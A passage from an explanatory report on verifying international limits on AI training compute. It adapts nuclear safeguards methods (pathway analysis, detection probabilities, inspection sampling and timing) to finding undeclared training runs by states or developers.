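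AI may change which sources are most useful. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article published by the CIA, argues that AI will make technical intelligence cheap to collect but flood analysts with disinformation and noise, making human sources more important. A verifier could then have far more leads than it does today but find each one harder to trust.

### Plan A's estimate for covert projects

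Plan A tries to estimate how much compute a government could hide from a joint search by the United States and China. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* covers this in a supplement, "Covert AI Projects". According to *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by Scott Alexander, who helped write Plan A, the two countries could locate 98.5% of existing chips, and a project using the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

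The estimate assumes that most chips are in enormous data centres that are hard to hide. Inspectors would trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. The estimate also assumes that both governments control the chip factories and let each other's auditors inspect them, so a secret project could not keep buying new chips. The delay is long because the project has a small share of the world's compute. In one branch of the scenario, it has about 500,000 H100-equivalents when the world has about 200 million. The delay would be shorter if the project obtained many of the improved training methods other developers discovered.

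The 98.5% figure is a share of chips, not the chance of finding a secret project. Inspectors could locate 98.5% of a country's chips and still have no chance of finding a project that used only the remaining 1.5%.

How much a hidden 1.5% matters depends on what the agreement prohibits. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Hiding 1.5% of them would mean 30,000 undeclared H100-equivalents, enough to pass 10^25 FLOP in about ten days. Plan A can tolerate a hidden stock of that size because its goal is to prevent a decisive advantage, but an agreement that banned every undeclared run above 10^25 FLOP could not tolerate it.

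Relying on customer records is also questionable. Epoch AI's median estimate is that chips smuggled into China made up about 3% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, twice the share that Plan A predicts will remain hidden. Nvidia's records would lead inspectors to the original buyers of those chips, but some of those buyers were shell companies. Inspectors might still find many of the chips in large data centres. Today's smuggled chips will also be a smaller share of the total by 2029, when the scenario's agreement begins, though smuggling may continue until then.

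In a post on further research for AI 2040, Thomas Larsen wrote that many members of the team had different intuitions about covert projects and that substantial uncertainty remained.

### How a search should change belief

None of these signals has a published detection rate for secret AI projects, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a verifier thinks there is a 10% chance that a country has a hidden project. The verifier's search would find a real project 80% of the time, but would also raise a false alarm in 5% of countries without one.

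Of 1,000 countries in this position, about 100 would have a hidden project, and the search would find 80 of them and miss 20. Of the 900 honest countries, 45 would set off a false alarm and 855 would not. If the search finds nothing, the country is one of 875, of which 20 have a project, so the probability of a project falls from 10% to about 2%. If the search raises an alarm, the country is one of 125, of which 80 have a project, so the probability rises to 64%, and more than a third of alarms would be false even with a fairly good search.

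Bayes' rule gives the same answers and makes it easier to add further evidence:

*Odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of this evidence if there is a project ÷ chance of it if there is none)*

The starting odds are 1 to 9. An alarm is 16 times as likely with a project as without one (80% ÷ 5%), so the odds become 16 to 9, which is 64%. The starting belief has a large effect on the result:

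| Probability before the search | After finding nothing | After an alarm |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 0.2% | 14% |
| 10% | 2% | 64% |
| 30% | 8% | 87% |

Two governments could accept the same search results and still disagree about whether a country was cheating, because one trusted that country much less to begin with.

A single detection rate can also conceal how often a search misses small sites. Suppose the 10% chance of a hidden project is split evenly between a large one, which the search would find 80% of the time, and a small one, which it would find only 10% of the time. Finding nothing then lowers the total chance only to about 6%, and more than four-fifths of that is the chance of a small project. Repeating the same search would do little to reduce the chance of a small project.

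The more buildings a verifier examines, the more false alarms it should expect. If it checked 1,000 large industrial buildings in a country and wrongly suspected 5% of the innocent ones, it would raise about 50 false alarms. To keep the chance of even one false alarm to 5%, it could wrongly suspect only about one innocent building in 20,000. Satellite analysts would therefore need other evidence to rule out most of the buildings they first suspected.

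### When two signals are really one

A verifier would look for a second signal to confirm the first. If thermal images and electricity records each had an 80% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate, and their errors were unrelated, each alarm would multiply the odds of a hidden project by 16. Alarms from both would raise the probability from 10% to about 97%.

But an innocent steelworks would also produce both heat and a large electrical load, so the two signals are not independent. Suppose that when the thermal images give a false alarm, the electricity records also give one 60% of the time, and that when the images detect a real project, the records confirm it 90% of the time. The second alarm then multiplies the odds by only 1.5 (90% ÷ 60%), which raises the probability of a real project from 64% to 73%. A verifier that treated the signals as independent would think the case almost proved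 when there was still a 27% chance that the country was innocent.

Wrongly assuming that the two searches' errors are independent can also make a country look too safe. If both searches find nothing and their errors are independent, the probability of a hidden project falls from 10% to about 0.5%. But a small data centre has a small roof, uses less electricity and gives off less heat, so if one search misses it, the other probably will too. If the second search could find only what the first would have found, the probability would stay at about 2%, where the first search left it, however many times the verifier repeated the second.

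Sources from different organisations can overlap. The Federation's analyst had also worked on Epoch AI's map, and the Colossus case uses Epoch AI's annotated images and power estimates. If Epoch AI had misidentified the cooling equipment, both sources could contain the same error. A verifier would learn more from an employee who had worked inside the building, as long as their account wasn't based on the map.

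## Mapping the routes to a forbidden training run

A verifier can't watch every warehouse, power line and cloud account with equal care, so it needs to know which ways of cheating are practical in a given country. Nuclear inspectors work this out through pathway analysis. They list the sequences of steps by which a state could obtain weapons material, estimate how hard each would be and how long it would take, and rank them. The IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) describes pathway analysis as a structured technical method that involves no judgement about a state's intentions.

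### How inspectors draw the steps

The IAEA gives the example of a state with a declared uranium conversion plant and a declared research reactor. The state could take uranium from the plant, make it into targets in a secret workshop, irradiate the targets in the reactor to create plutonium, and extract the plutonium in a secret reprocessing plant. The agency would set its inspectors a separate goal for each step, from detecting the missing uranium to detecting the reprocessing. Even if they never found the workshop, they might notice the missing uranium or the misuse of the reactor.

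*The potential of open source information in supporting Acquisition Pathway Analysis*, by Renda, Kim and colleagues, describes the agency's four-stage procedure. Analysts gather information about the state's past, present and planned nuclear activities, map the technically plausible pathways, assess whether the state could carry out each step, and estimate how long each pathway would take. A step can be producing raw uranium or thorium at home, diverting declared material, misusing a declared facility, working in a secret facility or importing material secretly. A pathway counts as plausible only if it could yield one significant quantity within five years.

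The agency also keeps a "physical model", a set of documents covering the known techniques and the indicators that might reveal them. A strong indicator is both necessary and sufficient for an activity, so finding it proves the activity is taking place. A medium indicator is necessary but can have other causes, and a weak one may have no connection with the activity. By these definitions, a large stock of AI chips would be only a medium indicator of a large training run, and AI would probably have very few strong indicators.

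The IAEA now has software to make these analyses more consistent. It guides each state evaluation group through the same analysis and sets targets for detecting individual steps (Vincze, Mesojedec and colleagues, *PATHFINDER*, 2026).

### The network method from Jülich

Listner, Canty and colleagues at Forschungszentrum Jülich, a German research centre, and their collaborators have developed a more formal version. *Quantifying Detection Probabilities for Proliferation Activities in Undeclared Facilities* represents a country as a network in which each point is a form of nuclear material and each arrow is a process that turns one form into another. Two points can have several arrows between them, because a state might enrich uranium in a declared plant or a secret one. If the country has no declared enrichment plant, the analysts delete the arrow for misusing one, but they always keep the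 arrows for secret facilities.

Experts grade each process from 0 to 3 on technical difficulty, time and cost, where 0 is the most attractive to a state that wants to cheat. The average of the three grades is the weight of that process's arrow, and a pathway's length is the sum of its weights. A computer program then finds every pathway from the start to weapons material and sorts them by length. It keeps the longer pathways because a state might choose a harder route that inspectors were neglecting.

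Averaging the grades gives a process graded 3 for difficulty and 0 for time and cost a weight of 1, the same as a process graded 1 on all three. This is a drawback because the first process might be beyond the state's abilities.

### Adding the inspectors' choices

The ranking so far leaves out the risk of getting caught. In the last stage, Listner and colleagues treat inspection as a game in which the state chooses whether to comply or to follow one of the pathways, while the inspectors choose which steps to try to detect. If the state cheats, its expected payoff is:

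*Payoff = d × β − b × (1 − β)*

Here β is the chance that inspectors miss the whole pathway, d is the reward for success and b is the penalty for getting caught. The reward is 1 for the shortest pathway and 0.5 for one twice as long.

If compliance has a payoff of zero, a state does worse by cheating than by complying once the chance of detection exceeds d ÷ (b + d). With a penalty of 1, inspectors would need more than a 50% chance of detection on the shortest pathway and more than 33% on the one twice as long. With a penalty of 0.25, they would need more than 80% and 67%. False alarms raise these figures slightly because they harm honest states, which makes compliance less attractive.

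Listner and colleagues find β for a pathway by multiplying the chances of missing each step. If inspectors had a 70% chance of missing each of four steps, they would have a 24% chance of missing all four. The multiplication is valid only if the misses are independent, and they may not be if one government obstructs inspectors at every step.

The program then looks for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither side can gain by changing only its own. Listner and colleagues recommend inspection aims that make compliance the state's best choice in equilibrium. The verifier can also use this calculation to compare the cost of different aims when it turns its ranking into a schedule of visits.

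The method needs a detection probability for every step, and for secret facilities Listner and colleagues call this an unsolved task. They suggest four ways to estimate it:

- Assume that a full search for secret facilities works as well as a full inspection of declared ones, which has a 90% chance of detection in their example. Half the effort would then give 45%. They concede that it would be almost impossible to validate these figures.
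- Apply Bayes' rule to the indicators in the physical model. Someone would still have to supply a starting probability that the state is cheating. Using the same figure for every state would avoid discrimination but would hardly be realistic.
- Count past successes and failures. There are few known violations to count, and nobody can count the ones that are still secret.
- Estimate the errors at each of five stages of intelligence work, from planning to passing on the results. If each stage had a 10% chance of losing the vital clue, the inspectors would miss the activity 41% of the time.

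*Standardizing Acquisition Path Analysis*, by researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in the United States, scores how easy a secret facility would be to detect, without using explicit probabilities. These scores can help an analyst rank facilities, but the payoff formula would still need a probability.

### What the published examples show

In *Formalizing Acquisition Path Analysis for the IAEA's State-Level Concept* (2015), Niemeyer, Listner and colleagues tested the Jülich method on a hypothetical state and produced a ranked list of pathways. In *Acquisition Path Analysis Modeling Using the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2016), Stein, Rezniczek and colleagues applied it to Iran under the 2015 nuclear deal. They judged the model useful for analysing pathways and proposed improvements. Neither study could measure how well the method finds real cheating, because that would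 require testing it on a country whose secret activities the researchers already knew.

An example from arms control is closer to the AI problem. *Systems Approach to Arms Control Verification* (Allen, Dreicer and colleagues, 2015) describes a workshop about an imaginary treaty between two nuclear-armed states. The treaty caps each state's total warheads and lets it deploy at most 500. In one pathway, a state loads reserve warheads onto reserve aircraft, raising its deployed total to 660. It has declared all the warheads and aircraft and could lawfully keep them in reserve. It breaks the treaty only by putting them together, much as a company could break a compute limit by using declared chips for an undeclared run.

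The workshop also showed that analysts can't reuse the nuclear grades unchanged. Difficulty and cost do little to distinguish the options of a state that already has a full weapons programme. A single grade for speed could also rank the pathways wrongly, because a state might want extra warheads quickly or might prefer a slow build-up that is harder to notice.

It is also unclear how large a violation inspectors need to detect. A few warheads above a limit of 500 might threaten nobody, but finding even one could point to larger-scale cheating. *Developing a Systems Approach to Arms Control Verification* (Chen, Dreicer and colleagues, 2015) concludes that such detection goals depend mainly on the security concerns of the states involved. For AI, governments would similarly have to agree on how far above the limit a training run must be to matter, and how soon they need to know about it.

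### An illustrative map for AI

No published study appears to have applied the full method to AI, so the map and grades here are an illustration. Suppose an agreement bans undeclared training runs above 10^25 FLOP and, like MIRI's draft, sets a lower limit for further training of existing models. To break it, a developer would need control of enough chips, a powered site where the chips can work together, and time to train the model.

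| Category | What it needs | Most visible step |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared work at a declared site | Time on chips the country already has | The run itself, if it leaves a gap in the site's use accounts |
| Undeclared site | Thousands of chips, a building and power | Acquiring the chips or, for a large site, construction |
| Capacity rented abroad | A cloud provider and money | The rental, in the provider's customer records |
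| Domestic chip production | A factory, specialised equipment and skilled staff, then a site | Building and equipping the factory |
| Starting from an existing model | A copy of a capable model and some computing time | Obtaining the model, unless it is already public |

Domestic chip production and existing models are parts of a route, because the chips still need a site and an existing model reduces the training left to do. To list complete routes, the analyst has to combine the categories. The developer could use declared chips where they are, move them to a hidden site, fill a hidden site with smuggled chips, fill one with home-made chips, or rent chips abroad. Each option could start with a new model or an existing one, which makes ten routes. If the developer could also split the work across any combination of the five options, there would be 62 routes.

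The next table grades the simple routes for an imaginary country that has 200,000 declared AI chips but no advanced chip factory. Each figure is the average of invented grades for difficulty, time and cost, as in the Jülich method. For example, preparing a hidden building scores 1, 2 and 1, which averages about 1.3. A lower total means a more attractive route.

| Route | Chips | Site | Training a new model | Total | Total with an existing model |
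|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Declared chips at a declared site | 0.3 | 0 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.0 | 0 | 1.7 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| Declared chips moved to a hidden site | 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 3.7 | 2.7 |
| Smuggled chips at a hidden site | 2.0 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| Home-made chips at a hidden site | 3.0 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 6.0 | 5.0 |

The most attractive route requires no purchases or construction, so satellite images and trade records would be little help in detecting it. A verifier that focused on finding secret buildings in this country would be checking routes that are harder for the country to use.

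The order could be different for another country. If this country already had a factory making advanced chips, the grade for obtaining home-made chips might fall from 3.0 to 1.0. The total for that route would then be 4.0, making it more attractive than smuggling. A country with only a few hundred declared chips could not use them to finish a run of this size in a reasonable time, so renting would probably rank first.

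These totals leave out the risk of detection, which a developer would take into account. If inspectors watched the declared sites closely, the developer might prefer a hidden one despite the extra work. Scher and Thiergart think the risk of covert, widely spread training may force verifiers to monitor even relatively small data centres.

Existing models are the hardest part to map. If a company keeps a model secret, strong security can stop others from obtaining it, and Scher and Thiergart list protecting models against theft among the measures that need to start early. But if the developer has already published the model for anyone to download, a verifier can't remove it as a starting point for further training.

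### How long the training takes

The simplest time to estimate is that of the training run itself:

*Training time = training compute ÷ (number of chips × speed per chip × utilisation)*

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that chips sustain in practice. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP a second, completes 4 × 10^18 FLOP a second at 40% utilisation. It would finish a run of 10^25 FLOP in about 29 days. It would reach 10^23 FLOP, MIRI's ceiling for further training of an existing model, in about seven hours.

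The formula is exact, but a verifier would have to estimate the numbers that go into it. If it knew only that a developer had between 5,000 and 20,000 of these chips, running at 30–50% utilisation, reaching 10^25 FLOP could take from 12 to 77 days. Spreading the work across distant sites might also slow the training. If utilisation fell from 40% to 20%, the 29-day run would take 58 days.

To estimate how long the whole route takes, the verifier has to add preparation time. Preparation would usually take more than a year for a purpose-built data centre, but almost no time for declared chips that are already running.

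### Why time estimates go wrong

Nuclear analysts have decades more experience of estimating preparation times, but their estimates of how long a pathway would take can still be "fraught with uncertainty and subject to bias", according to a review of proposed methods and historical evidence by Kim, Renda and Cojazzi (2016). They warn that this could make safeguards less effective and less efficient.

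Part of the difficulty is that a determined government can change how a project is run. Renda and colleagues cite a plutonium project in the Manhattan Project, the US wartime effort to build an atomic bomb. It would have taken nearly two decades in peacetime. Its managers finished in less than half that time by speeding up the steps and doing some in parallel, so an analyst who assumed the normal pace would have overestimated the time by about ten years.

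Projects can also take longer than the engineering suggests. Renda and colleagues cite Britain's Blue Streak missile programme to show that even an advanced state can't be sure of mastering a hard new technology. They also quote a 2009 study by Sweeney and colleagues, which found that engineering-management methods tend to mispredict when a state will have its first nuclear device. Motives and institutional obstacles often mattered more than the engineering.

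A method that leaves out intentions lets an analyst judge a state's technical ability without accusing it of anything, but how quickly the state uses that ability depends partly on how much it wants the result. The analyst could cautiously assume the fastest technically possible time for every country, but that would make many unlikely routes look urgent.

The most worrying evidence comes from Montgomery and Mount's 2014 study of US estimates of foreign nuclear programmes, cited by Renda and colleagues. It suggests that intelligence agencies sometimes underestimated a country's capabilities by about five years. The IAEA uses a period of the same length to decide whether a pathway is plausible, so analysts could set a pathway aside as more than five years away when the state already had the capability.

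Public sources can add to the confusion. Renda and colleagues contrast two claims about enriching uranium. One is that every method needs sophisticated technology in large, expensive facilities, and the other is that a country with little industry could do it in a small centrifuge plant. Analysts who read different literature could therefore reach very different estimates of how long the same state would need.

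Diversion from a declared facility is easier to estimate than work at a secret one, because it depends mainly on material and equipment that inspectors already know about. At a secret facility, the state can choose the location, staff, budget and often the technology, so inspectors have to guess much more. The same would probably be true of AI. The formula should give a fair estimate for declared chips, but nobody outside a secret project would know how many chips it had or when they would arrive.

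Renda, Kim and Cojazzi (2015) propose judging plausibility on a sounder basis, treating each step's difficulty formally, and assessing the uncertainty in the information collected. They also want guidance on factors outside the analysis that could affect the time needed. The Jülich program can apply the same rules to every country, which makes its results more consistent. But it starts from experts' grades, so any bias the experts share will carry over to every country's results. Kim and colleagues call replacing human judgement with algorithms a contentious issue that needs evidence to settle.

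A verifier for AI could at least publish a range for how long each route would take, instead of a single estimate, and keep any route whose range crossed the cut-off. It could also record its forecasts and check them later, for example by comparing a declared data centre's expected build time with its actual one. These checks would show how accurate its forecasts were for declared projects, but secret projects might proceed differently.

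### Why AI routes change faster

The compute needed to train a capable AI model falls sharply every year, unlike the plutonium needed for a bomb. Scher and colleagues cite a trend in which the compute needed falls to a third each year. If that continued, a model that takes 10^25 FLOP to train today would take about 3.3 × 10^24 in a year and 1.1 × 10^24 in two years. The cluster of 10,000 chips would need 29 days to train it now, about 10 days next year and 3 days the year after.

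Better methods let a developer achieve more without reaching a fixed limit of 10^25 FLOP, but they do not change how long it takes to reach that limit. If governments kept the limit where it was, the map would still show the routes to breaking the law but would miss more and more of the routes to a dangerous model. If they lowered the limit to keep up, the verifier would have to consider smaller clusters, along with sites it had previously excluded.

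Faster chips also shorten a training run. Replacing every H100 in a cluster with a B200 would cut the training time to about two-fifths of the original if utilisation stayed the same.

Post-training is the further training developers do after the main run, often to improve particular skills. If post-training accounts for more of a model's abilities, a developer can start from a lawful model and do less new training. A model may also produce better answers when it has more compute for inference, so a map that ended at the finished training run would leave out data centres that ran the model but never trained it.

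Scher and Thiergart propose dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones outside. The slow connections could carry the text that a model produces but not the much larger updates that chips exchange during training, so it would be hard to use the whole site for one large run. A route could open if developers found a training method that needed far less communication between chips, or if the dangerous work shifted to inference. In either case, the site would need a new grade.

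The IAEA's five-year test for plausible pathways would not suit AI either. If the compute needed fell by two-thirds every year, it would fall by a factor of 243 in five years. A route that requires 10,000 chips today would require about 41, and almost any country would have such a route. Nobody knows whether the trend will last that long, but even two or three more years of it would put many more countries on the list. A shorter period, perhaps a year, would keep the list useful.

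As a rough rule, the verifier should redraw the map before its times are wrong by a factor of two. If the compute needed falls to a third each year, it halves about every seven and a half months. If the country's computing capacity also grows 2.5-fold a year, the pace Epoch AI estimates for worldwide chip sales, the time it needs for the training run halves about every four months. On these assumptions, the verifier should update the map's times and grades every three months or so. It could review the structure of the network once a year, because the broad categories would change more slowly.

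Some events should prompt an immediate update. A new domestic chip factory or the discovery that a large shipment of chips had disappeared would change one country's map. If a developer published a model close to the forbidden level of capability, the verifier would have to redraw the map for every country.

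## Deciding where and how often to inspect

Once the routes are mapped and ranked, inspectors still have to decide which places to visit and how often. Nuclear inspectors first set an objective for each step on a route, then decide what probability of meeting it they want, and then choose the visits and office work that should achieve that probability.

### From a route to a visit

In one of the IAEA's examples, a state takes spent fuel from a declared reactor and extracts the plutonium in a shielded laboratory at its research reactor. The agency's possible measures range from checking material accounts and building designs to open-source research and complementary access. To decide how often and how thoroughly to use them, the agency ranks its objectives. An objective gets higher priority if the state could readily complete the route it covers, if the material is close to usable in a weapon,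 if inspectors have a good chance of meeting the objective, or if it covers several routes.

The number of routes an inspection covers would matter for AI too. In the illustrative map, a developer could use declared chips where they are or move them to a hidden site, and frequent checks on those chips would help against both.

Since the late 1980s, the IAEA's standard criteria have specified a high (90%), medium (50%) or low (20%) probability of detection, depending on the material and the purpose of the inspection. But the criteria listed activities without the objectives behind them, and the agency says inspectors came to focus on completing the list.

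A performance target is the probability of detection that the verifier aims to achieve on a route within a set time. The table gives illustrative targets for the imaginary country with 200,000 declared chips and no advanced chip factory, using two of the IAEA's levels.

| Route | Objective | Target | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared chips at a declared site | Detect an undeclared training run | 90% within 30 days of its start | Power meters and unannounced visits |
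| Chips rented abroad | Detect a rental large enough for a forbidden run | 90% within 30 days | Frequent checks of cloud providers' customer records |
| Declared chips moved to a hidden site | Detect the removal of 3,200 chips | 50% within 30 days | Cameras at the gates and checks of random serial numbers |
| Smuggled chips at a hidden site | Detect the site | A full review every three months | Satellite images, trade records and visits to suspicious buildings |

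The last target is a frequency because nobody has a reliable detection probability for hidden sites.

### Performance targets for a whole state

In *Performance Targets for Safeguards Effectiveness at the State Level*, US officials Goodman, Adams and Lockwood (2019) call performance targets an essential part of the state-level concept. They argue that the IAEA needs targets to define effective inspection, to work out how often and how thoroughly to inspect, and to judge afterwards whether inspections succeeded. Targets would also let member states hold the agency to account. They would have to rest on genuine measures of effectiveness, and the three officials expect well-defined targets to reduce complaints of discrimination.

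*Developing State Level Approaches under the State Level Concept* (Budlong Sylvester, Boyer and colleagues, 2014) explains how a common standard could produce different inspections. The highest-priority routes in every state would have to meet the same standard of coverage, while lower-priority routes would have lower targets. A country with 50 data centres would then receive more visits than one with five, even though both faced the same target.

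The method works less well for secret facilities. Lockwood, Gazze and Goodman's *The Role of Performance Targets in Safeguards* argues for tying targets to the probability of timely detection, but says nobody can quantify the detection of undeclared activities in the same way. It suggests measuring "due diligence" instead, meaning whether the agency looks for signs of secret work, follows them up and keeps its knowledge of the state's capabilities current. Arno's *Performance Targets for IAEA Detection of Undeclared Nuclear Activities* (2022) reports that IAEA presentations suggested defining these targets by how often the agency carries out particular analyses and, where possible, field visits. It uses several fictional states to show how to choose the frequencies.

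This is practical, but it partly brings back the problem with the old criteria. An AI verifier could complete all four of its yearly reviews and still have little chance of noticing 3,200 chips in an ordinary warehouse.

The nuclear record gives reason for caution. *How Well Will the IAEA Be Able To Safeguard More Nuclear Materials* (Roberts, 2012) examined the four most prominent recent cases of illicit nuclear activity. In all four, the IAEA appeared to meet its formal goals for timely detection while the state was cheating, but it detected the violation only in North Korea.

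Methods for turning performance targets into inspection schedules are also unfinished. The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2022) lists 15 top-priority capabilities for which the agency wanted outside support. One is the ability to derive the frequency and intensity of inspections from performance targets and to determine detection probabilities. The agency has since added targets to its procedure, but outsiders can't check the numbers for any state.

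### How many sites to sample

Suppose a country declares 50 data centres, two of them are breaking the rules, and a visit to either would always reveal the breach. Inspectors choose sites at random and visit each at most once. With *N* sites, *k* of them in breach, and *n* visits:

*Chance of finding a breach = 1 − C(N − k, n) ÷ C(N, n)*

Here C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose *n* sites from *N*. With ten visits, the first offending site has a 40 in 50 chance of escaping inspection. If it does, the second has a 39 in 49 chance. Both escape about 64% of the time, so inspectors find a breach about 36% of the time. With twenty visits, they find one about 64% of the time.

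| Random visits | Two sites in breach | One site in breach | Two in breach, but each visit misses half the time |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 36% | 20% | 19% |
| 20 | 64% | 40% | 36% |
| 34 | 90% | 68% | 57% |

If visits miss half the breaches they should find, inspectors need about 20 visits to find as many as ten fully reliable visits would. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* sets out a procedure meant to make visits reliable. The company submits its records beforehand, inspectors match the chips' serial numbers to them, and auditors take photographs that record the time and place. The paper also warns that people can forge inspections, citing the Super Micro case. Even without forgery, matching serial numbers would show where the chips were but not what they had computed.

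A verifier can apply the same arithmetic to pieces of a computation. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes a way for customers to audit AI services whose inner workings are secret. If somebody has tampered with 100 of the 1,000 blocks in a computation, checking ten at random gives about a 65% chance of finding at least one of them.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that each chip occasionally save a record of the model in its memory, and that inspectors examine the records of a random sample of chips. If a forbidden run used 3,200 of the imaginary country's 200,000 chips, a sample of 143 would have a 90% chance of including at least one chip from the run. For a run on 10,000 chips, a sample of 45 would give the same chance. But if the country had 50 sites of equal size, the 143 chips would probably be spread over about 47 of them, so inspectors would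 still have to visit nearly every site unless they could read some records remotely.

None of these samples can include a data centre missing from the declared list.

### Following the weakest route

The verifier therefore has to divide its effort between checking declared sites and searching for undeclared ones. In another illustration, the chance of detection on each route is:

*Chance of detection = 1 − e^(−ax)*

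Here *x* is the number of inspection days and *a* is how productive each day is. Each additional day adds less than the one before. Suppose *a* is 0.10 for declared sites and 0.02 for undeclared ones, which are harder to find, and the verifier has 60 days.

| Days on declared sites | Days on undeclared sites | Detection at declared sites | Detection at undeclared sites |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 30 | 30 | 95% | 45% |
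| 23 | 37 | 90% | 52% |
| 10 | 50 | 63% | 63% |

With an equal split, a violator would avoid the declared sites and take the other route, where the chance of escape is 55%. Moving 20 days to the search raises the chance of detection there to 63% and lowers it to 63% at declared sites, so the violator no longer gains by switching. Any other split would leave one route with a lower chance of detection, and the violator would choose that route.

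But if a violator chose its route by tossing a coin, the 10–50 split would catch it only 63% of the time on average, compared with 70% for the equal split. The unequal split is better only if the violator can learn or guess where inspectors go. A government that hosts the inspectors would almost certainly know.

The example also treats both routes as equally attractive, but using a hidden site takes more work. In the illustrative map, the route that moved declared chips to a hidden site was nearly twice as long as the one that used them in place. By the Jülich payoff formula, with a penalty of 1, deterring a state requires a 50% chance of detection on the shortest route and 33% on one twice as long. The verifier could achieve both with about 27 days of inspection, seven at declared sites and 20 at undeclared ones. With a penalty of 0.25, the required chances rise to 80% and 67%, which would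 take 71 days and exceed the budget. A credible threat of serious consequences could therefore greatly reduce the inspection needed.

The figure of 0.02 is the weakest part of the calculation. People long considered such numbers impossible to estimate because a secret facility could be anywhere in a state and nobody knows which clue would reveal it, according to Listner and colleagues. But they argue that an inspectorate can't justify how it divides its budget between known and unknown sites without one. The next table shows how much the best split depends on the guess.

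| Productivity of a day's search for undeclared sites | Best split (declared / undeclared) | Detection on both routes |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.01 | 5 / 55 days | 42% |
| 0.02 | 10 / 50 days | 63% |
| 0.04 | 17 / 43 days | 82% |

The search gets most of the days in all three cases, so a verifier can favour it without knowing the number precisely. But the chance of detection it promises depends on that number, so publishing "63%" would greatly overstate what the verifier knows.

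The formula also assumes that every day offers a fresh chance of success. This fails if inspectors spend 50 days on the same satellite images. It also fails if a tip-off leads them straight to a site, since one day might then achieve more than the other 49. The formula further assumes that the violator uses a single route, but a violator could split a run between declared and hidden chips. Inspectors would then have two chances to notice something, though each part would be smaller and perhaps harder to detect. Days also aren't freely interchangeable, because an engineer who checks chips may not be able to analyze images.

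### How long to leave between visits

The IAEA's standard criteria set timeliness goals of one month for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is ready for weapons use, three months for the same material in spent fuel, and one year for material that needs more processing. Roberts gives a conversion time of 7–10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium, so a state could finish converting either one between monthly inspections.

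In *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) doubt that a verifier could set a similar timetable for AI. Nuclear inspectors can estimate a state's "breakout time", the time needed to make enough material for one weapon, but nobody can reliably predict when more compute will produce a dangerous new ability. This is a serious objection to timing inspections by what a model can do. The objection is weaker if the agreement limits compute, because the formula for training time then gives an approximate breakout time of 29 days for 10,000 chips to reach 10^25 FLOP.

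If the operator knew that inspectors came every 30 days, it could start a prohibited training run just after they left and finish before they returned. It might not need to finish between visits, since developers save copies of a model during training and can resume later. The operator could pause a three-month run before each visit and show inspectors a lawful job.

Random timing removes this option. If unannounced visits come at random moments, with an average of *T* days between them, the chance that at least one falls during a run of *L* days is:

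*Chance of a visit during the run = 1 − e^(−L ÷ T)*

| Length of run | Visits every 91 days on average | Every 30 days | Every 7 days |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 90 days (about 3,200 chips) | 63% | 95% | over 99% |
| 29 days (10,000 chips) | 27% | 62% | 98% |
| 6 days (about 50,000 chips) | 6% | 18% | 58% |

The largest clusters finish a training run fastest, so they need the most frequent visits. To meet the illustrative target of a 90% chance of detecting a forbidden run within 30 days at a declared site, inspectors would have to visit at random times, on average once every 13 days. For 50 sites this comes to about 1,400 visits a year, nearly half the number of field verifications the IAEA carried out worldwide in 2025. This assumes that inspectors recognise every forbidden run they see.

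Reliable records would let inspectors come less often. Under Shavit's design, the chips' saved records could reveal a training run from the past few months, so quarterly visits might be enough to discover it. By then, however, somebody could have copied the finished model, and inspectors would have no way to trace every copy. Late discovery might still justify punishment, which might deter others.

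Power meters could detect training sooner. Earlier tests involved cooperative users, but *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) considers operators who try to disguise their training. When the software analysed only five minutes of power data at a time, it caught some disguised runs in just 1–7% of cases. With longer observation, it flagged 68% of one group of runs within an hour and all of them within six hours. In another group, it flagged 44% within an hour and 87% after a day, which is soon enough for a run that lasts weeks.

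One version of the method raised two false alarms in 2,000 day-long tests in which no training took place. If that rate held at 50 data centres every day, the verifier would have to investigate about 18 false alarms a year. The software can also misclassify some lawful work as training. A meter would be even less useful at a site that had declared a lawful training run, because forbidden training uses the same hardware and may differ only in its code and data.

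### Visits at short notice

In 2014 the IAEA reported short-notice routine inspections at 46 facilities in 13 states, and arrangements for unannounced inspections at 50 facilities in 23 states. It can combine such visits with "mailbox" declarations, in which an operator electronically files details of its work that it can't later withdraw. Inspectors then arrive at random and check some of the declarations. A data centre could also file a daily record of its jobs, so that its operator would have to commit to an account before knowing which day inspectors would examine.

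How much notice the verifier can give before an inspection depends on what it wants to find. Moving thousands of chips takes trucks and time, so inspectors who arrived within a day might still find them, but an operator could stop a training run in minutes. A long run is easier to catch than a short one only if meters or logs record it, so unannounced visits work best alongside them.

Verifiers can replace some visits with equipment. Scher and Thiergart suggest joint monitoring of a data centre's fence and gates, as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed for some sites under the START nuclear arms treaty. They think verifiers could have this working in under two years. Baker and colleagues add cameras that show whether they have been tampered with, and an inspection of the building's design to rule out hidden rooms. By watching the gates, verifiers could detect stolen chips without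 repeatedly counting the ones inside, but they would learn nothing about how the remaining chips were used.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a framework by Brundage and colleagues in which the highest level of assurance combines short-notice visits with hardware tests and monitoring designed to catch active deception. They consider that level not yet feasible, technically or organisationally. Inspectors can visit data centres now, but it is much harder to arrange a visit that would expose a government determined to deceive them.

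### Challenge inspections

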